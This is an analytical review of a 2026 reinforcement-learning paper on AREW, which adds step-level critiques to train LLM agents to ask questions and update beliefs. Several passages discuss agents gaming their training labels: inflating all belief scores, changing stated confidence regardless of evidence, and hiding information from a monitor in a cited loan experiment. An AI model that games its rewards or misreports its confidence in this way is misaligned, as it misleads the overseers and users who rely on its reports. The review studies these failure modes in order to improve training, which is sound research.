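In the main experiments, agents trained with AREW outscored agents trained with PPO alone in all 28 comparisons, by 0.4 to 67 points. Zou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on seven tasks: the gated film task with two or three attributes, the full film task with six or eight, MediQ, and an easy and a hard version of FloDial.

The experiments compared three agents for each model and task: one trained on the outcome reward alone, one with critiques on its questions, and one with critiques on both its questions and its belief updates. Each agent trained for 200 PPO steps. A fixed rule simulated the user in the film tasks, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct did so in the others.

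### Scores on the seven tasks

These are seven of the fourteen combinations of model and task. Scores are out of 100. The score is the average improvement in the agent's guess on the full film task, and the percentage of successful episodes on the other tasks.

| Model and task | Untrained | PPO alone | Critiques on questions | Critiques on questions and updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gated film task, 3 attributes | 12.33 | 11.00 | 73.00 | 77.67 |
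| Qwen, gated film task, 3 attributes | 10.00 | 18.33 | 32.00 | 80.33 |
| Llama, full film task, 6 attributes | 5.70 | 6.00 | 56.91 | 54.65 |
| Llama, full film task, 8 attributes | 3.14 | 55.21 | 55.61 | 61.28 |
| Qwen, MediQ | 39.00 | 50.50 | 57.25 | 61.25 |
| Llama, MediQ | 35.25 | 63.50 | 71.75 | 70.75 |
| Qwen, FloDial-Easy | 24.33 | 37.33 | 43.67 | 41.00 |

The largest gain is Llama's on the gated film task with three attributes, from 11.00 to 77.67. With both kinds of critique, eight of the fourteen gains are between 10 and 28 points. One of these is on MediQ, where Qwen went from diagnosing half the patients correctly to about three in five. Critiques on questions alone made almost no difference to Llama on the full film task with eight attributes (55.21 against 55.61).

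Zou and colleagues claim "up to 60% improvements" in the abstract of their March 2026 preprint. The 60 must be in points, because a rise from 11.00 to 77.67 is a relative improvement of about 600%. They changed the wording to "up to 60-point gains" in the conference version.

Adding critiques of belief updates to critiques of questions raised the score in 11 of 14 cases. The score fell by less than 3 points in the other three: Qwen on FloDial-Easy, Llama on MediQ, and Llama on the full film task with six attributes. The gain depends heavily on the model. On the gated film task with three attributes, Llama scored 73.00 with question critiques alone, while Qwen scored only 32.00 and rose to 80.33 when belief critiques were added. Question critiques also improved the measured quality of the agents' belief updates, which fits the theory.

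Zou and colleagues also tested o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, without training it on the tasks. It scored 21.15 on the gated film task with three attributes and 26.33 on FloDial-Hard, far below the AREW agents. On MediQ it scored 74.67, higher than any of the trained agents. Several agents trained with PPO alone also beat o4-mini on the film and troubleshooting tasks, so its low scores there are stronger evidence for the value of training on a task than for the value of AREW.

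### Why some gains are so large

Three of the fourteen gains with both kinds of critique are above 45 points, and in all three cases PPO alone had left the model close to its untrained score. The other eleven average about 15 points. Self-locking could explain the pattern, because directional critiques would help most when an agent can't start learning from the outcome reward alone.

A bad PPO run could also explain AREW's gain of almost 49 points for Llama on the full film task with six attributes. With PPO alone, Llama scored 55.21 with eight attributes but only 6.00 with six. Six should be easier, and o4-mini, untrained Qwen and PPO-trained Qwen all did better with six. Llama's FloDial results are similarly odd. PPO raised its score on the hard version from 17.33 to 31.00 but left it unchanged at 24.33 on the easy one. If a second PPO run with six attributes had gone as well as the run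 with eight, AREW's gain there would have vanished. Readers can't check this because the published tables give one score per agent, with no repeated runs or error bars.

The gated film task's gains also look larger because its threshold for success is low, a rise of 0.03 in cosine similarity. If the true weights were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the starting guess would already have a similarity of about 0.87, and reaching just over 0.90 would count as a success. After AREW training, Qwen's average update raised the similarity by 0.014, so three average updates would be enough. After PPO alone, the average update lowered it by 0.005. A success rate of 80% therefore means that the agent usually learned something about the user's taste, but may still not have known it well.

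### Did the agents ask better questions?

To check whether AREW improved how agents gather and use information, Zou and colleagues returned to the question and update scores from their diagnosis of self-locking, and to GPT-5's ratings. These are the results for Qwen trained with PPO, with AREW using both kinds of critique:

| Task | Behaviour | Paper's own score, PPO alone | Paper's own score, AREW | GPT-5 rating, PPO alone | GPT-5 rating, AREW |
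|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated film task, 3 attributes | Questions | 0.049 | 0.834 | 0.177 | 0.669 |
| Gated film task, 3 attributes | Updates | −0.005 | 0.014 | 0.238 | 0.459 |
| MediQ | Questions | 0.222 | 0.539 | 0.275 | 0.335 |
| MediQ | Updates | 0.060 | 0.103 | 0.355 | 0.666 |
| FloDial-Hard | Questions | 0.250 | 0.370 | 0.343 | 0.468 |
| FloDial-Hard | Updates | 0.130 | 0.790 | 0.495 | 0.636 |

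Every score rose, but the paper's own scores are weak evidence of improvement because they overlap with the critiques. On the film task, a question scores 1 under almost the same rule that earns it a +1 during training, so the rise from 0.049 to 0.834 shows that the agent learned what it was trained to do. GPT-5's ratings, which weren't part of the training, also rose a lot on the film task.

The two measures differ more on updates in FloDial-Hard, where the paper's own score rose by 0.66 and GPT-5's rating rose by 0.14. The paper's score uses the same test as the critique, which is whether the agent became more confident in the true fault after a "Yes" or "No". An agent could always pass this test by raising the score of every candidate fault, whatever the customer said. The trained agent must have learned more than that, since its success rate doubled from 21.33 to 42.33, but the difference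 between the measures suggests that some of the apparent improvement in its updates came from learning to pass the test.

MediQ shows a similar difference for questions. Over eight questions, the AREW agent would obtain about 4.3 new facts, compared with 1.8 for the agent trained with PPO alone. GPT-5's rating of the questions rose only from 0.275 to 0.335. The critique rewards any new question that the patient can answer, so the agent may have learned mainly which questions the simulated patient answers. However, the fact count and the rating use different scales, and the rating of the AREW agent's belief updates nearly doubled.

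Zou and colleagues also trained Qwen with GRPO and GSPO, for 100 steps instead of 200. Self-locking still occurred, although both algorithms compare several attempts at the same task. AREW again improved final performance and the scores for questions and updates. These results appear only in charts, so the gains are harder to compare with PPO's. The tests make it less likely that AREW merely compensates for a badly trained critic, because neither GRPO nor GSPO uses one.

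### Customer service

The conference version adds two tasks from $\tau^2$-bench, which Barres and colleagues introduced in 2025. In its telecom problems, a customer reports a fault such as a phone with no mobile data. The agent can look up and change the customer's account, but the customer controls the phone. To fix the problem, the agent may have to get the customer to check a setting, report its value and change it. In this family of benchmarks, success depends on the final state of the accounts and devices, so an agent gets no credit for a helpful conversation if the fault remains.

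The benchmark also has a setting without a customer. The agent receives a description of the fault and operates all the tools itself, including those on the phone. This tests whether the agent can find and repair the fault when it doesn't also have to guide another person.

Working alone, the agent trained with AREW made fewer tool errors and used fewer tokens than the agent trained with PPO. AREW labels failed calls −1 during training, so it directly trains the agent to make fewer tool errors. No label is based on token count, but an agent that stops repeating calls would also write less.

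The result with a simulated customer is more informative because it concerns the task's own reward. After 70 training steps, the average reward was 0.20 for the agent trained with PPO alone and 0.50 for the agent trained with AREW. If the reward is the benchmark's usual pass or fail, these are success rates of 20% and 50%.

The AREW agent also relied less on customers to carry out repairs. That is an improvement when the agent can do the repair itself, but some repairs can only be done by the customer. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) gives an example from the same telecom tasks in which the agent has to recognise this and guide the customer through the repair. An agent that never gave such instructions would fail those cases. The AREW agent's higher reward suggests that it didn't stop giving them altogether. Its labels may still have discouraged them, because the labels apply to steps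 that call a tool, and a message asking the customer to restart the phone isn't a tool call.

These experiments extend AREW beyond guessing games with a fixed list of answers, but they test less of the method because the agent doesn't state its beliefs and there are no labels on updates.

### How much could be chance?

If MediQ has 400 test cases, as its scores suggest, Qwen's gain of 10.75 points is about three standard errors. On FloDial-Easy, which seems to have 300 cases, Qwen's gain of 3.67 points is less than one standard error. These standard errors account only for the choice of test cases, but two training runs with identical settings can also produce agents of different quality.

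A study by another group, *PCQC* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), indicates how much results can vary between runs. The group trained Qwen3-8B to interview simulated patients, using cases derived partly from MediQ, and ran each method three times. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.4 to 4.2 points, depending on the method and the test set. With a standard deviation of 4.2, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 6 points. Three of AREW's gains with both kinds of critique are about that size or slightly larger: Qwen's on FloDial-Easy, and Llama's on MediQ (7.25) and the full film task with eight attributes (6.07).

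The film task may vary even more between runs, judging by AREW's erratic scores when Zou and colleagues added errors to the labels. Still, chance is a poor explanation for the overall pattern. All fourteen agents trained with both kinds of critique beat their baselines, which would happen about once in 16,000 tries if AREW had no effect. That calculation assumes AREW and the baselines were tuned equally well, and AREW has an extra setting, its strength, that a team can adjust. Even so, the evidence that AREW helps is much stronger than the evidence for how much it helps on any one task.

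### Extra information for one side

The comparison with PPO alone is also unequal, because AREW's training uses more information. In an episode of the gated film task, PPO receives only the final result, whether the guess passed. AREW can receive up to twenty more labels, from up to ten questions and ten updates, and half of them are based on the user's true weights. An agent that gets a hint at every step should learn faster than one that gets a single result at the end, whatever formula applies the hints.

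This fits the earlier comparison, in which an intermediate reward built from the same labels achieved most of AREW's gain. The main results therefore measure the combined effect of the labels and the reweighting. They also leave out other ways of improving credit assignment, such as T3, the earlier method by Zou and colleagues.

Labels that depend on the correct answer can also reward guessing over justified uncertainty. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an object hidden under one of four cups. The agent has lifted two cups, and the object must be under cup 2 or cup 4. A judge who knows that it is under cup 4 may reward the agent for guessing cup 4 and penalise it for correctly saying that both are possible. The FloDial rule for updates has the same weakness. When a customer's answer fits two faults equally well, an agent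 that keeps its scores for them equal and unchanged gets −1, while an agent that raises one at random gets +1 half the time.

Sin and colleagues avoid this by having the simulator calculate which answers are still consistent with the evidence, and scoring each action against those answers. Guessing cup 4 then scores about −7 whether or not the object is there, while lifting another cup scores close to zero. The simulator must be able to list every possible answer and what each action would reveal, which is feasible for cups and other puzzles but much harder when the simulator models patients.

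### Evidence from other groups

Searches found no independent replication of AREW, no later paper that uses it as a baseline, and no public copy of the ICML reviews. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) cites the work for the idea of self-locking but doesn't test it. But other groups have tested the broader claim that feedback on individual steps helps agents gather information.

Li and colleagues ran the closest test. At selected points in an interview, the agent proposes four questions. The simulated patient answers all four, though the interview continues from only one, and a separate model estimates how strongly each answer supports the correct diagnosis. Training favours the questions that scored above the average of the four, so unlike AREW's MediQ rule, this method can rank two questions that the patient can answer.

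Averaged over four test sets, the method was 63.10% accurate, compared with 58.72% for GRPO trained on the final diagnosis alone. Li and colleagues had used one of these sets to choose among versions of each agent. On the other three, the average gain was about 3.7 points, and on one of those it was only 0.2. The method also uses privileged information, but its gains are much smaller than most of AREW's. Its agents started out stronger, because they had first learned from example consultations.

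In that study, outcome-only training raised average accuracy from 49.54% to 58.72% and the number of questions per interview from 1.5 to 2.3. Sin and colleagues trained three models that read images and had to decide when they had seen enough to answer. These agents performed worse on average after GRPO or PPO training with the outcome reward than they had before training. Rewarding each action based on the evidence improved on the untrained model in all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

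They also examined where the improvement came from. On their three benchmarks, the trained agents answered with sufficient evidence in 51%, 12% and 74% of episodes, compared with 8%, 0.4% and 36% before training. Given the same amount of evidence, the agents' answers were no more accurate than before, and each step added about as much evidence as it did before training, so the agents improved by searching for longer. Analyzing AREW's results in the same way would show whether its agents ask better questions, interpret the answers better or both, without relying on measures that resemble the training labels.

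Most of these experiments use models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. *MedAction* (2026) uses a larger model, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen, as a diagnostic agent. It rewards the agent for ordering a medical test only if the next belief update doesn't move its leading diagnosis farther from the truth. With this reward, the leading diagnosis moved farther from the truth after 4.6% of tests, compared with 15.2% when the agent was rewarded for ordering the same tests as a reference list. The paper also reports that the benefit of reinforcement learning grew with model size. Neither result shows how AREW would perform on a larger model, which might start outside the self-locking regime and have less to gain.

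AREW also trained and tested its agents with the same kind of simulated user. An agent that had adapted to the way Qwen2.5-14B simulates a patient would score well on MediQ but might do worse with a different model, let alone a person. Li and colleagues partly address this by testing on cases from a separate clinical source, where their method still scored almost 6 points higher than GRPO, but the same model simulated the patient throughout.

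For the telecom tasks, *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) offers a better design to copy. It compares outcome-only GRPO with a version that adds credit based on the simulated customer's private reactions. Both start from the same model and use the same simulator and training data, and each has three training runs at two model sizes. Applying this design to AREW and a baseline that gets the same labels would show how much of the increase from 0.20 to 0.50 remains.

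## How accurate must the critiques be, and when does the method fail?

Critiques for a real task will contain mistakes. Zou and colleagues trained AREW agents with 10%, 30% and 40% of the labels flipped at random, in addition to the 20% and 50% runs already described. The full series can test their theory, which gives a prediction for every flip rate $\alpha$.

### What the theory predicts

In the theory, the benefit of the critiques is proportional to $2\,\text{Acc} - 1$, where Acc is the weighted accuracy of the labels. Suppose the labels have a weighted accuracy of $q$ before any flips. A correct label stays correct with probability $1-\alpha$, and a wrong one becomes correct with probability $\alpha$, so

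$$\text{Acc}_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,q + \alpha\,(1-q), \qquad 2\,\text{Acc}_\alpha - 1 = (1-2\alpha)(2q-1).$$

Flipping a fraction $\alpha$ of the labels therefore multiplies the benefit by $1-2\alpha$, however accurate the labels were before. A flip rate of 10% should leave 80% of the benefit, 30% should leave 40%, and 50% should leave none, while higher rates should make the labels harmful.

This calculation does not account for AREW dividing each correction by the number of labels with the same sign. If one question in ten is informative and only that question is labelled +1, it gets the full $+\lambda$. If two of the nine useless questions are also wrongly labelled +1, each of the three gets only $+\lambda/3$.

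Label errors therefore hurt weak agents more than the formula implies. Suppose an agent asks ten questions, each with a 5% chance of being informative, about the rate in the film task for the agent trained only on the outcome reward. Flipping 10% of the question labels leaves 61% of the average difference between the corrections for informative and uninformative questions, and flipping 20% leaves 37%. If half the agent's questions were informative, the figures would be 80% and 60%, as the formula predicts.

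### Scores with flipped labels

The scores below are predicted by assuming that AREW's gain over the outcome reward is proportional to $1-2\alpha$. With the outcome reward alone, the agent scored 18.3 on the gated film task with three attributes and 21.3 on FloDial-Hard.

| Labels flipped | Film task, predicted | Film task, actual | FloDial-Hard, predicted | FloDial-Hard, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
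| none | 80.3 | 80.3 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| 10% | 67.9 | 40.0 | 33.1 | 30.3 |
| 20% | 55.5 | 65.0 | 30.1 | 29.0 |
| 30% | 43.1 | 31.3 | 27.2 | 27.6 |
| 40% | 30.7 | 22.3 | 24.2 | 30.6 |
| 50% | 18.3 | 30.3 | 21.3 | 23.3 |

Zou and colleagues describe the decline as gradual and consistent with their theory. This is fair for FloDial-Hard, where only the score at 40% is far from the prediction. But the scores there cover such a small range that many other curves would fit about as well.

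On the film task, the score falls by 40 points when 10% of the labels are flipped and recovers 25 of those points when 20% are, rather than declining gradually. With half the labels flipped, it is still 12 points above the score for the outcome reward alone. If the test set has 300 cases, each score has a standard error of less than 3 points, so the choice of test cases can't explain these differences.

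The theory describes how one update affects the agent's questions, but the scores were measured after 200 updates. A weaker correction could leave the agent stuck for most of training, so the score could fall faster than $1-2\alpha$. That might explain the low scores at 10%, 30% and 40%, but it can't explain why the agent did better with 20% of its labels flipped than with 10%.

### Chance or a side effect?

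The simplest explanation is that training runs differ by chance. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-4B-Base over three training seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. Most standard deviations were between 1 and 3 points, and the largest was 6.9. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the accuracy of a fine-tuned model with 35 billion parameters varied by 7.7 points between seeds, more than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe the study tested.

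Testing adds some variation too. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) tested five models with ten seeds each and found that scores on multi-turn tasks deviated by up to about 3%, because small early differences can change the rest of a conversation. *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises against claiming that a method is stable or improves accuracy by 2 points based on a single seed.

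Variation of this size isn't enough to explain the film task result. Even with a standard deviation of 6.9 points, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 10. The theory predicts that the score at 20% would be 12 points below the score at 10%, but it was 25 points above, a discrepancy of 37 points.

Self-locking could make runs vary much more than usual, because one agent may escape early while another stays stuck until training ends. If half the runs ended near 30 and the other half near 80, the standard deviation would be 25 points. The experiment in which only negative labels were flipped also suggests large variation between runs. For the weak agent in the earlier calculation, flipping 30% of the negative labels should weaken the correction about as much as flipping 20% of all labels, yet the agents scored 30.67 and 65.00, respectively.

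Random corrections could also have a side effect. When half the labels are flipped, each correction is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the corrections average zero but still add noise. They also reach more episodes. With clean question labels, the weak agent would get a correction in about 40% of its episodes. With half of them flipped, it would get one in nearly every episode, because nearly all would contain labels of both signs.

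Studies show that training on random rewards can change a model even though the rewards contain no information about the task. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that random rewards made the outputs of small Qwen, Llama and OLMo models less varied when the training algorithm used the same clipping range for increases and decreases in probability. Zou and colleagues used this kind of clipping in their PPO runs.

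Less varied outputs don't reliably improve or worsen performance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that random rewards could improve stronger models, while weaker ones became unstable on harder datasets. The effect also depends on the training prompts. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when the prompts were mathematical. With general chat prompts, the model improved little on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another. All these studies randomised the reward itself, whereas AREW's agent still had an accurate final reward, so they show only that a side effect is possible.

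Repeated runs would help distinguish between the two explanations. A team could train ten agents on the outcome reward alone and ten using AREW with half the labels flipped. If the 12-point difference disappeared, it was probably chance. If it remained, random corrections would themselves have an effect, and the team could repeat the runs without clipping to see whether clipping causes it. Ten runs of each kind would be enough if the standard deviation between runs were 10 points, but the same precision would take about sixty of each if it were 25.

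Flip rates above 50% would test the theory more directly. With 80% of the labels flipped, an agent trained with AREW should score below one trained on the outcome reward alone.

### Slower learning or a worse result?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied errors in the outcome reward on both sides of this boundary. In their model, a right solution gets a reward of 0 with probability $\delta_{\text{FN}}$, and a wrong one gets a reward of 1 with probability $\delta_{\text{FP}}$. The difference between the average rewards for right and wrong solutions is

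$$J = 1 - \delta_{\text{FN}} - \delta_{\text{FP}}.$$

If both error rates are $\alpha$, then $J = 1-2\alpha$, the same factor as for flipped critiques. For GRPO, they show that the probability $p$ of a wrong solution changes at the rate

$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the noisy reward. Every other term on the right is positive, so the sign of $J$ alone decides whether the model improves. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

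As long as $J$ is positive, the theory predicts that noise slows learning but doesn't change the final accuracy. With $J = 0.5$, a model improves half as fast as it would with perfect rewards when it is wrong half the time, and about a third as fast once it is wrong only 10% of the time.

If noisy critiques worked the same way, an agent with 20% of its labels flipped would eventually catch up with one trained on clean labels. Zou and colleagues stopped after 200 steps, so we can't tell from their scores whether an agent is learning slowly or will never do better.

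The comparison has limits. In AREW, the final reward stays accurate when the critiques are noisy, so the agent always has one reliable source of feedback. But even unflipped critiques follow a labelling rule that can conflict with the final reward, as with the voltmeter question, and more training wouldn't remove that conflict.

### Missing and constant labels

Zou and colleagues also damaged the labels in more systematic ways, again with Qwen on the three-attribute gated film task. They removed all the labels on questions or all those on belief updates. In other runs, they kept only the labels from the first or last 40% of the turns and set the rest to 0. In a final set of runs, they kept the labels from the last 40% and replaced the earlier ones with 0, +1 or −1.

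Every version beat training on the outcome reward alone. Using both kinds of label worked better than using either alone. The paper shows these results only in charts and reports no repeated runs, so small differences between versions may not mean much.

The improvement from belief labels alone fits the theory of self-locking, in which an agent that uses replies better can then learn from the final reward to ask better questions. Measuring question quality in this version would show whether the agent's questions improved or whether it only made better use of the replies.

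Filling the missing labels with +1 hurt performance more than filling them with −1. Zou and colleagues take this as a sign that false encouragement is especially damaging. Another possible explanation, based on AREW's formula, is that a constant label doesn't favour any question over another but does change the counts that determine the other corrections.

Suppose the agent asks ten questions, a program fills in the first six labels, and question labels are counted separately from belief labels. For the last four questions, the table shows the average difference between the correction for an informative question and the correction for an uninformative one, as a multiple of $\lambda$.

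| Earlier labels | 5% of questions are informative | 95% of questions are informative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| −1 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| +1 | 0.40 | 0.94 |

For a weak agent, six false positives dilute the bonus for a rare good question, while six false negatives hardly matter. For a strong agent, the pattern reverses. The result may therefore depend on the agent asking poor questions at the start. If it had already asked good ones, −1 might have been the more harmful choice.

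### Errors that always favour the same mistake

Randomly flipping labels is a mild test because it affects every kind of question equally. Suppose an agent chooses equally often among five kinds of question, and 80% of the labels are correct. If the errors are random, each useful kind gets +1 in 80% of cases and each useless kind in 20%, so training still favours the useful ones. If all the errors fall on one useless kind, such as asking which hand a patient writes with, that kind gets +1 every time, just as a useful question about medicines does. The agent then can't learn from the labels to prefer the question about medicines.

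Errors of this kind would also undermine the prediction that noise only slows learning. Rad and colleagues assume that every wrong solution has the same chance of passing. If one wrong solution always passed, the algorithm would treat it as a right one. They also show that when several solutions earn the same reward, the one that was most common at the start eventually replaces the others. If the same held for labelled questions, an agent could settle on asking about the patient's writing hand because that was already the question it asked most often.

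*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) shows how an average can hide such errors. Researchers trained models from three families to write programs, using test suites that let some wrong programs pass. During training, the share of rewards that went to wrong programs fell in one family and stayed flat in the other two, even when training lasted twice as long. But close to half of the reward that leaked through the tests went to programs with real bugs, and these programs were concentrated in tasks that static analysis could predict.

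That study rewarded whole programs, so it doesn't measure how agents exploit labels on single steps. But it does suggest checking critiques separately for each kind of question as well as measuring their overall accuracy. In MediQ, a developer could group the questions by topic and compare how often the questions on each topic get +1 with how often they help a stronger model reach the diagnosis.

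In other groups' experiments, agents exploited feedback on single steps. AREW would reduce the gain from some of these exploits more than from others. Agents would gain less by prolonging an episode, as the teachers trained by Wan and colleagues did, because the positive corrections share a fixed total of $\lambda$. But this limit doesn't help when a single decision satisfies its labelling rule in an unhelpful way, like the summaries that hid nationality in the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues. AREW would reinforce such a decision in every episode that also contained a negative label.

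If a critique gives a bad decision a positive label, the final reward would discourage that decision only if it led to worse results. A self-locked agent's choice of question hardly affects the result, so asking a useless question barely lowers its final reward. A bad labelling rule can therefore most easily mislead the agents that most need critiques.

### How strong should the correction be?

Zou and colleagues varied the strength $\lambda$ of the correction. When it was too weak, the agent improved slowly and remained largely stuck. When it was too strong, the reward rose faster at first, but training often became unstable and eventually collapsed.

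They conjecture that a large correction amplifies advantage estimates that are already noisy and puts too much emphasis on a few steps. The second effect follows from the formula, since if only one of ten questions is informative, it gets $+\lambda$ while each of the others gets $-\lambda/9$. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the critic's predictions stay between them, outcome advantages lie between −1 and 1, so with $\lambda = 2$ one wrong label could outweigh any outcome advantage.

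It is less clear that a large correction amplifies noisy estimates, because AREW adds the correction to the outcome advantage, which leaves the error in that estimate unchanged. Another possible cause of the collapse is that the labels keep changing the policy after the agent has learned what it can from them, because AREW's objective has no maximum. Limiting the correction for any single step in one run, and reducing $\lambda$ as training progresses in another, could help to distinguish these causes. If only the limit prevented the collapse, the emphasis on a few steps would be the more likely cause.

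Noisy labels make it harder to choose a good correction strength, $\lambda$. If flipped labels reduce the average correction to 60% of its original size, raising $\lambda$ by two-thirds restores the average but also increases the random part by two-thirds. Zou and colleagues don't report whether they chose a new $\lambda$ for each flip rate. If they used one value throughout, some of the lost performance may come from too weak a correction, and a better $\lambda$ might recover it.

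### What happens to stated confidence?

The belief labels create a different problem because they turn a measurement of the agent's beliefs into a training target. AREW reinforces updates that change the agent's reported beliefs in approved ways, so the agent may learn to report different scores without judging the evidence any better.

Suppose the evidence gives a fault a 70% chance of being the true one, and the agent raises its score for that fault alone. Under the FloDial rule, it gets +1 in 70% of such cases and −1 in the other 30%. The average label is +0.4 whether the score started at 0.5 or 0.9, so the labels give the agent no reason to stop at 0.7. A calibrated method would give it one. For example, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the score and the truth (1 if the fault is the true one, 0 if it isn't) is lowest on average when the score is 0.7.

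The rule's labels may encourage overconfidence in some episodes, but they may also penalise justified certainty in others. An agent might start with a score of 0.5 for the true fault and raise it by the permitted 0.1 after each of five informative replies. The score is then at its limit of 1 and can't rise again, so every further "Yes" or "No" earns the agent −1.

In MediQ, an agent could satisfy the rule for informative replies by changing its scores after each one, whatever the patient said. A developer could then no longer conclude from a change in scores that the agent had understood the patient.

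The final reward in MediQ and FloDial gives little protection against this, because it depends only on whether the agent's decision is right. An agent that picks the correct diagnosis earns the same reward whether its score is 0.6 or 0.99.

Such changes would matter to a clinic that used the scores to decide which patients should see a doctor. If the clinic referred everyone whose leading diagnosis scored below 0.8, it would refer fewer patients once the agent had learned to state higher scores, even if the agent were no more reliable. Training could also improve the scores, since an agent that makes better use of replies could become accurate enough to justify its higher confidence.

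Zou and colleagues report no measure of calibration, so the effect of AREW on stated confidence is untested. They did try a reworded readout prompt, but measured only reward. The test was fairly mild because the new prompt affected the size of the changes in confidence, while most belief labels in the film task depend on the direction of those changes.

A direct test would be to collect every case in which the agent gives its leading diagnosis a score of about 0.8 and count how often that diagnosis is right, before and after training. An agent trained with question labels alone would be a useful comparison, because AREW never corrects that agent's stated scores. If only the agent trained with belief labels became overconfident, those labels would be the likely cause.

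Researchers could also test whether the agent's behaviour still depends on its scores. Before and after training, they could alter the agent's previous scores and have it choose a question again, as Zou and colleagues do for their stricter MediQ labels, and count how often its question changes. A lower count after training could mean that the agent had stopped relying on its stated scores, or that it had found a question worth asking whatever the scores were. To help tell these apart, researchers could alter the scores just before the final diagnosis, since an agent that relies on them should then change its answer.
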